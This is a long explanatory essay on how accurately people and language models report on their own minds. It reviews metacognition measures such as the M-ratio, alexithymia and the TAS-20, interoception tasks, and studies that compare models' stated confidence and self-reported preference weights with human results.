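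Brain damage, however, can affect one kind of metacognition without the other, as in the patients who became worse at judging their vision but not their memory. When researchers magnetically stimulated another region, the precuneus, in healthy people, it changed their metacognition for memory but not for vision.

Results from tests of general knowledge are also mixed. Fleur and colleagues summarise a 2023 study of metacognition in perception, memory, and knowledge of nutrition and global economics. Efficiency, which the M-ratio measures, was more consistent across these subjects than raw sensitivity was. The two knowledge quizzes were an exception, even though they seem to require similar thinking. Someone who accurately judges what she knows about nutrition may still misjudge what she knows about economics.

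People probably have some general ability to judge their own answers, and a good deal of ability that is specific to each task. Fleming adds that intelligence alone does not explain what the different tests share. In two large studies, metacognitive accuracy was more closely related to other measures of metacognition than to IQ.

### Can people get better at it?

Feedback may help people judge when they are right. Fleming describes a 2019 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which people received feedback on their confidence over about two weeks. Their metacognition improved both on the task they had practised and on other tasks. But in 2022, Rouy and colleagues found that the rewards used in this training mainly changed how people used the confidence scale. Participants may have learned to report their confidence more usefully without getting better at sensing when they were wrong.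 That would still help a team decide whose judgment to trust, but it would be less helpful to someone deciding alone whether to check her work.

Meditation might improve metacognition because many kinds involve paying close attention to one's own thoughts and sensations. Fleming cites a 2014 experiment by Baird and colleagues in which meditation training did improve metacognition, but only in some domains.

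Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012), in *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, studied awareness of the body instead of confidence. They asked 38 people with 1 to 15,000 hours of meditation experience to attend to each part of their body in turn, then rate how clear or intense the sensations had been in 20 places, such as the lips, palms and back. They compared these ratings with published figures on how sensitive each place is to touch and how much of the brain's touch area is devoted to it. The average correlation was 0.44 among the nine most experienced meditators and −0.11 among the nine least experienced.

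This is weak evidence that meditation improves introspection. People who are already good at noticing sensations may be more likely to keep meditating, and the experienced group was also about 20 years older on average. A more serious problem is that the ground truth came from other people's bodies. A meditator with unusually sensitive shins would lose points for reporting them correctly. Someone could also score well without attending to her body, just by having heard that fingertips and lips are more sensitive than backs. Fox and colleagues call their study preliminary. They also note that when earlier studies compared meditators' reports with physical measurements, one found an advantage for meditators and others found an unclear difference or none.

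### Knowing that you are right without knowing why

Much of the research suggests that people infer their confidence from clues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind, so they need not know how they reached the answer. These clues are often reliable, since quick answers are more likely to be right on many tasks, but they can also mislead. Fleming describes experiments in which people expected to remember words better if the words were in larger type, although the size made no difference to their memory. In another experiment, researchers showed participants disgusted faces too briefly for them to notice, and this changed how confident they were about which way some dots were moving.

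A high M-ratio doesn't prove privileged access either. Someone looking over a participant's shoulder could see which grids had almost equal numbers of X's and O's and which answers took her a long time, and might use this to predict her mistakes about as well as she could.

Experiments on movement show that people can tell whether they succeeded without knowing what their hands did to succeed. Mazancieux and colleagues describe people who reached for a target while researchers distorted what they saw of their own movements. The participants corrected their hand movements appropriately but misjudged the effect of the distortion. In related research, people's confidence tracked their performance even when they failed to report the distortion.

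## What does alexithymia show about access to one's own feelings?

Some people can tell that they are upset but not whether they are angry, sad or frightened. Psychologists call a lasting difficulty of this kind alexithymia. The usual test for it relies on people's own reports of how well they know their feelings and has no way to check them, so it can't confirm the poor introspective accuracy that alexithymia seems to involve.

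### Where the idea came from

The psychiatrist Peter Sifneos coined the word "alexithymia" in the early 1970s, from Greek roots meaning "without words for emotions". Doctors then thought that illnesses such as asthma, peptic ulcers and rheumatoid arthritis often had psychological causes, and Sifneos noticed that many patients with these illnesses struggled to say how they felt. According to *Alexithymia and Its Associations With Depression, Suicidality, and Aggression*, some seemed to him not to understand the word "feeling".

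Sifneos and colleagues, including John Nemiah, came to think that the trouble with words was a sign of a deeper problem. *A Scientometric Review of Alexithymia* lists the four main features they identified: difficulty identifying feelings and telling them apart from bodily sensations, difficulty describing feelings to others, more attention to outward events than to inner ones, and a limited imagination. Researchers still dispute whether limited imagination is a feature. Luminet and Nielson note in their 2024 review, *Alexithymia*, that some studies have found more fantasising in people with alexithymia, not less.

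Only the first feature is directly about introspection. Someone might know exactly what he feels but be unable to put it into words, or have little interest in it. *The Relationship Between Alexithymia and Emotional Awareness* (Maroti, Lilliengren and Bileviciute-Ljungar, 2018) describes it as an open question whether people with alexithymia cannot describe what they feel or are unaware of it. Luminet and Nielson cite a review in which 15 of 16 studies found problems with language, at least in emotional contexts. These problems could mean that people with alexithymia only lack words for their feelings, but someone who never learned to distinguish irritation from disappointment might also fail to notice which one he feels.

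Psychologists now treat alexithymia as a trait that everyone has to some degree, and as a difficulty rather than an inability. *Prevalence of alexithymia and its association with sociodemographic variables* (1999) reports that the scores of 1,285 Finns formed a bell curve, and says this confirms that alexithymia is a dimension of personality. The bell curve is weak evidence by itself, because adding up answers to many questions tends to produce one anyway. Still, the scores showed no sign of a separate group of people who lack access to their feelings.

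### Twenty statements about oneself

Most researchers measure alexithymia with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale (TAS-20), a questionnaire. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The statements fall into three groups:

- difficulty identifying feelings (seven statements), such as often being confused about which emotion one has, or being puzzled by sensations in one's body;
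- difficulty describing feelings (five statements), such as struggling to find the right words for them, or being told by other people to describe them more;
- externally oriented thinking (eight statements), such as preferring to let things happen without asking why they turned out that way.

Five statements count in reverse, so agreeing with "I am able to describe my feelings easily" lowers the score. Totals run from 20 to 100. According to *Mental Imagery in the Relationship between Alexithymia and Parental Psychological Control*, researchers usually take 61 or more as alexithymia, 52 to 60 as possible alexithymia, and 51 or less as its absence. Someone who gives the middle answer to every statement scores 60, one point below the cut-off for alexithymia.

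About one adult in ten scores 61 or higher on the scale. Mattila (2009), in *Alexithymia in Finnish General Population*, found that 9.9% of 5,454 Finnish adults did (11.9% of men and 8.1% of women). The figure was 10% among 1,859 people in *Alexithymia in the German general population* (2008) and 7.8% among 927 people in *Alexithymia Is Associated with Greater Risk of Chronic Pain and Negative Affect*, a Japanese study. But *Factors associated with alexithymia among the Lebanese population* reports 20.8%. Comparing countries is risky because the samples differ in age and education and because, as Luminet and Nielson point out, the scale does not work in quite the same way in every translation.

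The German study also makes it possible to turn a score into a percentile, the percentage of people who score lower. Men averaged 49.5, with a standard deviation of 9.3. For a man who scores 61, the calculation is:

(61 − 49.5) / 9.3 = 1.24 standard deviations above the mean

If men's scores follow a bell curve, that is higher than about 89% of them. The table gives the same calculation for other scores and groups. The students' percentiles use the mean of 41.6 and standard deviation of 9.2 that *Affect School for chronic benign pain patients showed improved alexithymia assessments* gives for Swedish psychology students.

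| TAS-20 score | German men | German women | Swedish psychology students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15th percentile | 19th | 43rd |
| 50 | 52nd | 58th | 82nd |
| 61 | 89th | 92nd | 98th |

A score of 50 is ordinary for a German man but high for a Swedish psychology student, so a percentile means little without a description of the sample. The same would be true of a language model's rank.

Each person's score is also uncertain. Bagby, Zito and colleagues (2025), in *Alexithymia and Impaired Mentalization*, estimated the scale's reliability at 0.83 from how well students' answers to the 20 statements agreed with one another. If the scale is equally reliable for German men, the margin of error on one man's score is about 7.5 points either way. A man who scores 50 could then be anywhere from roughly the 23rd to the 80th percentile.

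That is still much better than most measures of metacognition. Luminet and Nielson report that average scores change over time but that people tend to keep their places relative to one another, in some studies over 11 years. Distress might raise scores, since unhappy people may have more confusing feelings to sort out. But among outpatients taking medication for depression, both depression and alexithymia fell, and the change in one did not explain the change in the other. So there is good evidence that people differ consistently in how they answer the TAS-20, but this doesn't show that their answers are accurate.

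### Reporting that you cannot report

The TAS-20 relies on people to notice and report their own difficulty in identifying feelings. People who agree that they are often confused about their emotions have at least noticed the confusion. But a man who mistakes his anger for tiredness every time may not notice any confusion, and can sincerely answer that he is rarely confused. He would get the same low score as someone who identifies her own feelings perfectly.

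People can learn about their blind spots from others, so this is a practical problem rather than a logical contradiction. A husband whose wife keeps asking what he is feeling has good evidence that he doesn't say much about his feelings, and he can draw that conclusion without introspection. Maroti and colleagues cite an earlier argument that questionnaires like the TAS-20 measure people's beliefs about their emotional awareness, not the awareness itself. The questionnaires about inner speech raised a similar doubt when their results did not match what people reported when prompted by random beeps.

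Researchers have tried to check the scale against other measures, including a structured interview described in *Age and gender effect on alexithymia*. Agreement is strongest when the same person fills in both questionnaires.

| Compared with the TAS-20 | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable parts of two other questionnaires | 0.67 and 0.80 | Luminet and Nielson |
| The person's guess at how someone close would rate them | 0.80 | Bagby and colleagues |
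| A structured interview, in Japan | 0.49 | *Age and gender effect on alexithymia* |
| Actual ratings by someone close | 0.15 | Bagby and colleagues |
| A performance test of emotional awareness | −0.12 | Maroti and colleagues |

The last correlation is very weak. It is negative, as expected, because a high score on the performance test means good awareness.

An interviewer can ask for examples and judge the answers instead of taking them at face value. Luminet and Nielson describe high agreement between the TAS-20 and another interview, and treat this as support for the questionnaire. This support is limited because the interviewer depends on what the same person chooses to tell, as in descriptive experience sampling. Interviewers also have to agree with each other. *Development of a structured interview* notes that an earlier set of 12 ratings had not produced satisfactory agreement between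 raters. A structured version, tested on 92 young Japanese adults, reached an agreement of 0.75.

### What friends and relatives see

Bagby and colleagues asked 211 Canadian students to complete the TAS-20 and nominate someone who had known them for at least a year. These informants completed a version of the scale about the student, and the students guessed how their informant would answer. On average, the informants rated their closeness to the student at 8.8 out of 10, and more than half saw or spoke to the student every day.

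The students rated their own alexithymia at 49.2 on average, while the informants rated it at 55.6. The students' guesses about the informants' ratings were close to their own self-ratings but bore little relation to the ratings the informants gave. Bagby and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their own alexithymia and project their view of themselves onto others.

The disagreement is real, but the study can't show who was right. The six-point gap between the averages explains little of the low figure in the table. That statistic falls when one group gives higher ratings overall, but an ordinary correlation, which ignores the gap and can be calculated from the published standard deviations, is still only about 0.18. Closer friends did not agree with the students any better than more distant ones, although almost all the friends in the sample were close.

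Uncertainty alone could explain why the informants' average was higher than the students'. An informant who doesn't know whether a friend is puzzled by sensations in her body may choose the middle answer, and choosing it for every question gives a score of 60. The informants' ratings also varied less than the students', which fits this explanation. The results concern students in general, most of whom probably scored below the cut-off, so they don't establish that people with high alexithymia are especially bad at judging how they come across.

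Other observers have done no better. *Abnormalities in Automatic Processing of Illness-Related Stimuli in Self-Rated Alexithymia* found no correlation between self-ratings and observers' ratings in a community sample. The paper suggests that its observers may have lacked psychological training or wanted to be polite. It also notes that the earlier studies that found agreement used hospital inpatients, and that in one of them the patients' own psychotherapists did the rating. The observers in the homes study saw every choice, but friends see only the feelings that someone shows, and nobody knows how accurate friends' ratings are.

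### A test of emotional awareness

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale tests people's performance instead of having them rate their own ability. Test-takers read 20 emotional scenes, each involving themselves and one other person, and write about what each of the two would feel. Trained raters then score the answers. Maroti and colleagues combined 21 studies in which a total of 2,857 participants took both this test and the TAS-20. The average correlation was −0.12, with a plausible range of −0.18 to −0.06, and it shrank slightly when they allowed for unpublished studies.

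A correlation of −0.12 means that the two measures share about 1.5% of their variance. Noise might explain weak correlations between M-ratios, but it can't explain this one, because both measures are fairly reliable. Correcting for their reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.90 only changes the correlation to about −0.14.

So people who believe they know their feelings are hardly better than others at this test. That counts against using the TAS-20 as a measure of introspective ability, but it isn't decisive, because the test doesn't measure introspection. Its scenes are imaginary, so someone could write a sensitive answer about how she would feel if a friend won a prize they both wanted by using only what she knows about people in general, as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders did in the job-applicant experiment. A high score shows that a person has the concepts and words for emotions, but not that she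 can tell which emotion she has now.

### Does the problem start in the body?

Interoception means sensing the state of one's own body, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach. Some researchers argue that alexithymia is a general failure of interoception, and that people with the trait misjudge their emotions because they misjudge the bodily signals behind them. If so, the trait would be easier to check, because instruments can record a heartbeat. *The Specificity of the Link Between Alexithymia, Interoception, and Imitation* lists early evidence for the idea. People with high alexithymia were less accurate at detecting their heartbeat and reporting how aroused their bodies were, and had trouble recognising hunger, tiredness and temperature.

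Larger reviews give less clear results. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between interoceptive awareness and alexithymia* (2019) combined 66 samples totaling 7,146 people and found a small negative association between the two. *Alexithymia and Alcohol Use* reports no overall association between alexithymia and interoceptive accuracy, but 28 of the 32 studies that measured accuracy used the same disputed heartbeat task.

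In this task, a person sits still and silently counts her heartbeats without taking her pulse, while a device records them. In its basic form, the score is:

accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

A person with no interoception can outscore someone who feels about half of their heartbeats on a heartbeat-counting test. If both hearts beat 35 times in half a minute, a man who feels nothing but knows that his pulse is usually about 70 a minute can answer 35 and get a perfect 1. A woman who counts only the half she feels answers 18 and gets 0.51.

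*Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* explains that researchers cannot rule out this kind of guessing, and many have stopped using the task for that reason. *Validity Concerns About the Heartbeat Counting Task Extend to Alcohol Use disorder* (Billaux, Desmedt and colleagues, 2025) examined a version with instructions to report only the beats people feel, but researchers still have to trust that people follow them. Feeling the beat may not require interoception either. *Disentangling interoceptive abilities in alexithymia* points out that the heart makes the chest wall vibrate, so people may be feeling the beat by touch, and how easily they can do so depends partly on body fat and blood pressure.

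The main alternative is to play people a series of tones and ask whether the tones coincide with their heartbeats. Knowing their pulse rate doesn't help them, but they have to combine a sound with a sensation, and most perform close to chance, as *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* reports.

These faults weaken the evidence on both sides. In *Do we need to accurately perceive our heartbeats?*, Körmendi, Ferentzi and colleagues (2023) found no link between accuracy at perceiving heartbeats and alexithymia in 102 young people. With a sample of that size, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.19 in either direction, and if the test is poor, the true correlation could be even stronger.

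Questionnaires about the body give stronger results. Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception*, reviewed 32 studies with 7,819 participants. Alexithymia correlated at 0.57 with reported confusion about bodily states and at −0.30 with people's ratings of their own interoceptive accuracy. It also correlated at 0.36 with reports of bodily stress reactions, such as breathing problems. If these answers are right, people with high alexithymia notice plenty of bodily sensations but have trouble working out what the sensations mean.

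But these are self-reports too, so the correlations may show only that people who think they understand themselves poorly say so on every questionnaire. Some of the correlation is also built in, because the TAS-20 itself includes statements about puzzling bodily sensations. *Clarifying the relationship between alexithymia and subjective interoception* seems right to accept that the two are associated while finding serious theoretical and methodological problems with the claim that alexithymia simply is an interoceptive deficit.

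### From feelings to reasons

People who misidentify their feelings could easily be wrong about why they acted. A woman who mistakes her anger for tiredness may sincerely give the plausible explanation that she left a party because it was late, when she actually left because of something her brother said.

The TAS-20 includes a similar statement, about often not knowing why one is angry. Agreeing with it could be a sign of accurate introspection, since someone who admits she doesn't know why she is angry is giving a more accurate report than someone who confidently names the wrong cause. High scorers might therefore misread their feelings more often but confabulate less, because they have learned not to trust their first explanation.

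None of the studies above can settle this. Bagby, Maroti, Van Bael and their colleagues all studied feelings or bodily sensations, and none checked the reasons people gave against a known cause. In the homes study, questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict how accurately people reported how much weight they gave each attribute. But choosing between flats from a table probably involves little emotion, so the result may not apply to decisions made in anger.

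A suitable experiment would change people's feelings without telling them why. Researchers could irritate half the participants with a computer that kept freezing, then ask everyone how much of a bonus to share with a stranger and why. If the irritated people shared less but said they had based their decision on the stranger's needs, some of them would be wrong, but as in the detergent experiment, nobody could tell which ones. To score individuals, the researchers would have to vary each person's mood over many decisions and compare the mood's actual effect with the effect the person reported. They could then see whether the TAS-20, or ratings by friends, predicted who was right.

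### From feelings to confidence

It is also unclear whether people with high alexithymia have poor metacognitive sensitivity. *Confidence in Emotion Perception in Point-Light Displays* found that people's confidence in judging emotions from moving points of light varied with their alexithymia, but average confidence does not measure sensitivity. *Facial mimicry and metacognitive judgments in emotion recognition* did measure sensitivity and found it was lower in people with more autistic traits, with a correlation of −0.49 among 53 people.

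Alexithymia might explain this link between autistic traits and metacognition, since it is much more common in autistic people. *Emotional self-awareness in autism* combined 18 studies in which 41% of autistic participants scored 61 or more on the TAS-20, compared with 5% of non-autistic participants. But the link is only indirect evidence about alexithymia, and it was found when participants judged other people's emotions, not their own.

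*Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions* comes closer to introspection. Participants rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were, then how confident they were in each rating. Their confidence tracked accuracy better for pleasantness than for intensity. However, the researchers judged accuracy against people's typical responses, so someone who really felt unusually calm would be marked wrong, like the meditator with sensitive shins.

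A direct study would give the same people the TAS-20 and a long confidence task. It would need a large sample because both measures are noisy. If M-ratios have a reliability of 0.42 and the TAS-20 has a reliability of 0.83, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.18, and researchers would need roughly 250 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

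## How do language models score on tests that people have also taken?

Researchers have adapted two human tests for language models. In one, a model makes a series of choices and reports how much each attribute counted, as people did in the homes study. In the other, it answers questions and rates its confidence. Some models have scored close to the human average on both. But few studies gave people and models the same questions, so most comparisons are rough.

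### Training a model to choose for Macbeth

In the Macbeth experiment, published in May 2025, Plunkett and colleagues gave each of their 100 invented characters five random weights between −100 and 100. A formula like the one in the homes study used these weights to determine which of any two options the character would prefer.

The researchers trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used regression to find the weights that best explained those choices. These weights correlated with the characters' random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the characters' preferences.

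The researchers then collected self-reports. They showed each model ten more pairs of options per character and asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice. Every question was in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices. The researchers averaged the ten answers and correlated the averages with the weights they had inferred from the choices.

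| Correlation between reported and inferred weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from a copy that never saw the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

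To train the models in self-report, the researchers gave them the original random weights as the correct answers for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. A model that recited those weights perfectly would score only 0.84 or 0.87, because its choices did not follow them exactly. The trained models' scores were not far from this.

The last two rows of the table cover choices the models had never seen the characters make, such as Jean Valjean's choice of cereal. Here the models relied on their own ideas of what each character would want. Training in self-report still made their reports much more accurate, and Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training had improved the models' ability to explain their behaviour more generally.

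Part of the gain could come from learning to use the rating scale correctly. A negative weight on this scale means that more of the attribute makes an option worse. A model might at first answer 80 for price, meaning that price matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80. Practice with correct answers would fix this mistake without teaching the model anything about how it chooses. The new characters' preferences, unlike random weights, can also be guessed from general knowledge of people. A model could predict that Jean Valjean would want cheap cereal, choose the cheap one, and report that price matters.

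### Did the models match people?

Plunkett and colleagues compared the trained models with a human figure of 0.80 that was calculated differently. Morris and colleagues got the human figure by calculating a correlation for each person and averaging the results. For the models, Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters.

A pooled correlation is lower when people use the scale differently. Suppose Emma and Frank both have fitted weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three attributes. Emma reports 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, while Frank reports 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Both reports have the right order and spacing, so each person's correlation is 1. If a researcher pools their six answers, the correlation is 0.48, because Emma's numbers are each 0.6 higher than Frank's for the same weights.

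Morris and colleagues also published a pooled figure for each of their studies. It is a much closer match, but their model allows for differences between people and between attributes, so it is not quite the same statistic.

| Pooled accuracy of people | Everyone | Without those who used a single attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, first study | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Homes, second study | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Films | 0.52 | 0.43 |

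On this measure, the models did better than Plunkett and colleagues' own comparison suggests. After training in self-report, both models did at least as well as people in all three studies. When trained only on choices, they scored 0.54 and 0.50, similar to people who had weighed several attributes. The second comparison is fairer because the people had not seen examples of correct reports either.

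The tests also differed in other ways.

| | People | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes to report | Nine | Five |
| Whose preferences | Their own | An invented character's |
| Used a single attribute | About half for homes, 15% for films | Practically never |
| Reports | One round, after all the choices | Average of ten |
| Outsiders who saw the choices | Yes | No |

Averaging probably helps the models a good deal, because random errors in ten answers partly cancel out. People might also score higher if they reported their weights ten times. Having fewer attributes to track may help the models too.

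The lack of an outside observer matters most for deciding whether a model has introspected. Another model could serve the same purpose as the human observers in the homes study by looking at Macbeth's choices and saying what he wants. It might well do better than GPT-4o, since a simple regression can recover the weights from the choices. Even if it did worse, GPT-4o might only be repeating a description it learned as a side effect of training, which Singh and colleagues also consider possible.

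### Where would a model rank among people?

To rank a model among individual people, we need to calculate its score the same way as theirs. Atkinson and colleagues did this in October 2026 with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Late in training, it reached 0.83, an average of separate correlations for 100 characters. The human averages were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films.

Morris and colleagues display the full range of human scores in a histogram, and their published statistics are enough to estimate how spread out the scores are. In the first homes study, the mean was 0.80, the t-statistic for its difference from zero was 40, and there were 236 scores. The standard deviation is therefore:

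(0.80 / 40) × √236 = 0.31

The same calculation gives 0.22 for the second study of homes and 0.38 for films. So a score of 0.83 would be about 0.1 standard deviations above the mean in the first study of homes, 0.1 below it in the second, and 0.7 above it for films.

These figures can't be converted directly into ranks, because the scores don't follow a bell curve. In the first homes study, roughly four in ten people used a single attribute, named it correctly and scored close to 1. They would all beat the model, and so would some of the people who used several attributes. The model could therefore score above the mean but below most people. With films, where few people used a single attribute, the model would probably beat most people.

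The model's score is also an average over 100 characters, which cancels out most of the noise. Each person has only one score, based on nine attributes, and some of those who scored above 0.83 were lucky. We could compare the model's score for a single character with each person's score, but then the model would have a separate rank for each of the 100 characters.

Another problem is that the researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the model with the best average of two scores, one for following the hidden weights and one for reporting them accurately. That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to study what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate, but it means the 0.83 is probably higher than the typical score among the 15 models.

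Atkinson and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which did much worse. All learned to choose well, but none reported its weights accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative scores, which the researchers cannot explain. Google's Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters succeeded, but a much smaller Gemma 4 model did not.

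A model's training matters as well as its size. The 14-billion-parameter model gave much better reports when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, the successive stages through which a network processes its input. We therefore can't tell from a single score how well a model would do with different training.

### M-ratios for language models

There is more evidence about confidence, but it is harder to interpret. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey from July 2026, Liu, Gani and colleagues report that some studies find that models monitor themselves, while others find that models' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Several recent studies have therefore used the M-ratio, which adjusts for performance on the task.

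Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used it much as psychologists do. They gave three models tasks with two possible answers. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, with each sentence in a new conversation.

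| M-ratio, 2026 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

All nine ratios were reliably below 1, so none of the models used all the available information when rating its confidence. Guggenmos found a median of about 0.8 among people, so these models seem fairly typical compared with people.

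That comparison is loose, because people's M-ratios depend heavily on the task, and people who judged these sentences might average well above or below 0.8. The first task was also unusually easy for the models. All three had a d′ of about 3.2, which corresponds to roughly 95% correct, whereas experiments with people usually aim for about 75%. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, so the differences between models may partly reflect their settings.

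GPT-5's true M-ratio for speech and writing probably lies between 0.81 and 0.92, a narrow range because the test was so long. Individual people's M-ratios are much less reliable, so a model's score could be quite precise while the human scores it is compared with are mostly noise.

### The wording of the question changes the score

Models tend to rate their confidence in round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, three numbers accounted for more than three-quarters of the ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, but was right on only 79% of those.

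Dai and Wang then changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model had a higher M-ratio.

| M-ratio, 2026 | Scale of 0 to 100 | Scale of 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 |

With a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.84. Changing the scale presumably didn't change the information the models had about their answers, so the M-ratio partly measures how well a model uses the scale. Servajean and Servajean used a five-point scale, so they may have underestimated the models they tested.

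Dai and Wang's ratios are also not equivalent to human ones. Standard experiments calculate d′ from the answers, but Dai and Wang's formulas calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. Their figures can show that one scale works better than another for the same model, but GPT-5.2's 0.92 is not evidence that it beats the average person.

### Why two measures can rank models in opposite orders

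The area under the type 2 ROC curve can rank models differently from the M-ratio, because the area doesn't adjust for how easy the task is. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, DeepSeek had an area of 0.80 on positive and negative sentences, while Mistral had 0.67 on speech and writing. But Mistral had the higher M-ratio, 0.77 against DeepSeek's 0.69, which means it made better use of the information it had for judging its answers. DeepSeek's task was easier, with a d′ of 3.2 against 2.3, so even an ideal rater would have separated right answers from wrong ones more easily on that task.

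Cacioli reported a sharper conflict in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (March 2026). Four small open models answered trivia questions, and Cacioli measured their confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to the words of its own answer, rather than by asking the models how confident they were. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1.0, along with the M-ratios at a less random setting of 0.3.

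| Model | Right answers | d′ | Area under the curve | M-ratio at 1.0 | M-ratio at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43% | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 43% | 1.41 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54% | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.86 |

At a temperature of 1.0, Mistral ranked first of the four models by area under the curve but last by M-ratio, while Gemma ranked last by area under the curve and tied for first by M-ratio. The area under the curve follows d′ exactly in this table, whereas the M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. Mistral's meta-d′ was 1.36, well above Gemma's 0.99, but its M-ratio was lower because its d′ was so high. Cacioli concludes that Mistral is the worst of the four at monitoring its own answers.

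That conclusion is doubtful, because d′ has an unusual meaning here. Trivia questions have no two fixed answers to tell apart, so Cacioli defined d′ as how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, which is nearly what the area under the curve measures. This definition explains how Mistral could have the highest d′ with so few right answers. Dividing by d′ then removes much of what we want to measure, which is whether we can use the model's confidence to decide which answers to trust. Mistral's low ratio may instead mean that its probabilities don't fit the bell curves that the method assumes, since Cacioli notes that Mistral departed furthest from one of those assumptions.

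Cacioli also offers a practical test, in which Mistral's confidence was more useful than Gemma's for picking out correct answers. When each model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, Mistral's accuracy rises by 28 percentage points, to 71%, and Gemma's rises by 17, to 77%. Gemma still scores higher because it was more accurate to begin with.

The ranking by M-ratio also depends on the temperature, and changing it changes which model appears to have the best self-knowledge. At a temperature of 0.3, Gemma had the lowest ratio of the four and Mistral had the second-highest.

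Even a reliable ranking of this kind would not measure self-report. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare such indirect measures to experiments with rats, which wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident of a decision. They consider stated confidence the real test of a model's metacognition. Studies have consistently found that word probabilities track a model's accuracy better than its stated confidence does, so a score based on word probabilities probably overstates the model's ability to report on itself.

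### Letting models take back their answers

Another approach uses choices instead of numerical ratings. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith let people volunteer or withhold each of their answers. Cacioli adapted this for 20 models in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (April 2026). After each answer, the model could keep it or withdraw it. The score is the share of wrong answers the model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew, averaged over five kinds of task.

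Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, at 39 percentage points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 32. GPT-5.4 scored 28, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −1 because it kept almost everything. Cacioli describes the ranking by score as roughly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

The scores of accurate models depend on very few mistakes, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only two mistakes on one task with 88 questions (97.7% accuracy), and its score of 93 there was by far its best. Without that task, its average would have been about 26 instead of 39, and it would probably have lost first place. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) has the same problem. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano had a high area under the curve of 0.88 when diagnosing invented patients, but it made only seven mistakes in 108 diagnoses.

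Withdrawing an answer depends on caution as well as self-knowledge. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. It may still have had a good sense of which answers were safest. Similarly, the people who noticed a switched photograph but didn't mention it knew more than their behaviour showed.

### People and models answering the same questions

A few studies have tested people and models on the same questions. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) asked people, ChatGPT and Google's Bard to predict the results of American football games and say how confident they were. On average, ChatGPT's confidence matched its accuracy, Bard was somewhat overconfident, and people were very slightly underconfident.

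The more relevant result for introspective accuracy is how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones, which Cash and colleagues measured with a statistic called gamma. Gamma compares every right prediction with every wrong one, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. It is the share of pairs in which the right prediction had the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong one did. Gammas ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, with no significant differences between people and models. A gamma of 0.24 means that the right prediction had the higher confidence in 62% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

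The models matched people, but neither group did well on the task. Upsets are common in football, and fans can't predict which favourite will lose by knowing themselves better. Even an ideal introspector would score poorly on this test, so it can't reveal much about the difference between people and models.

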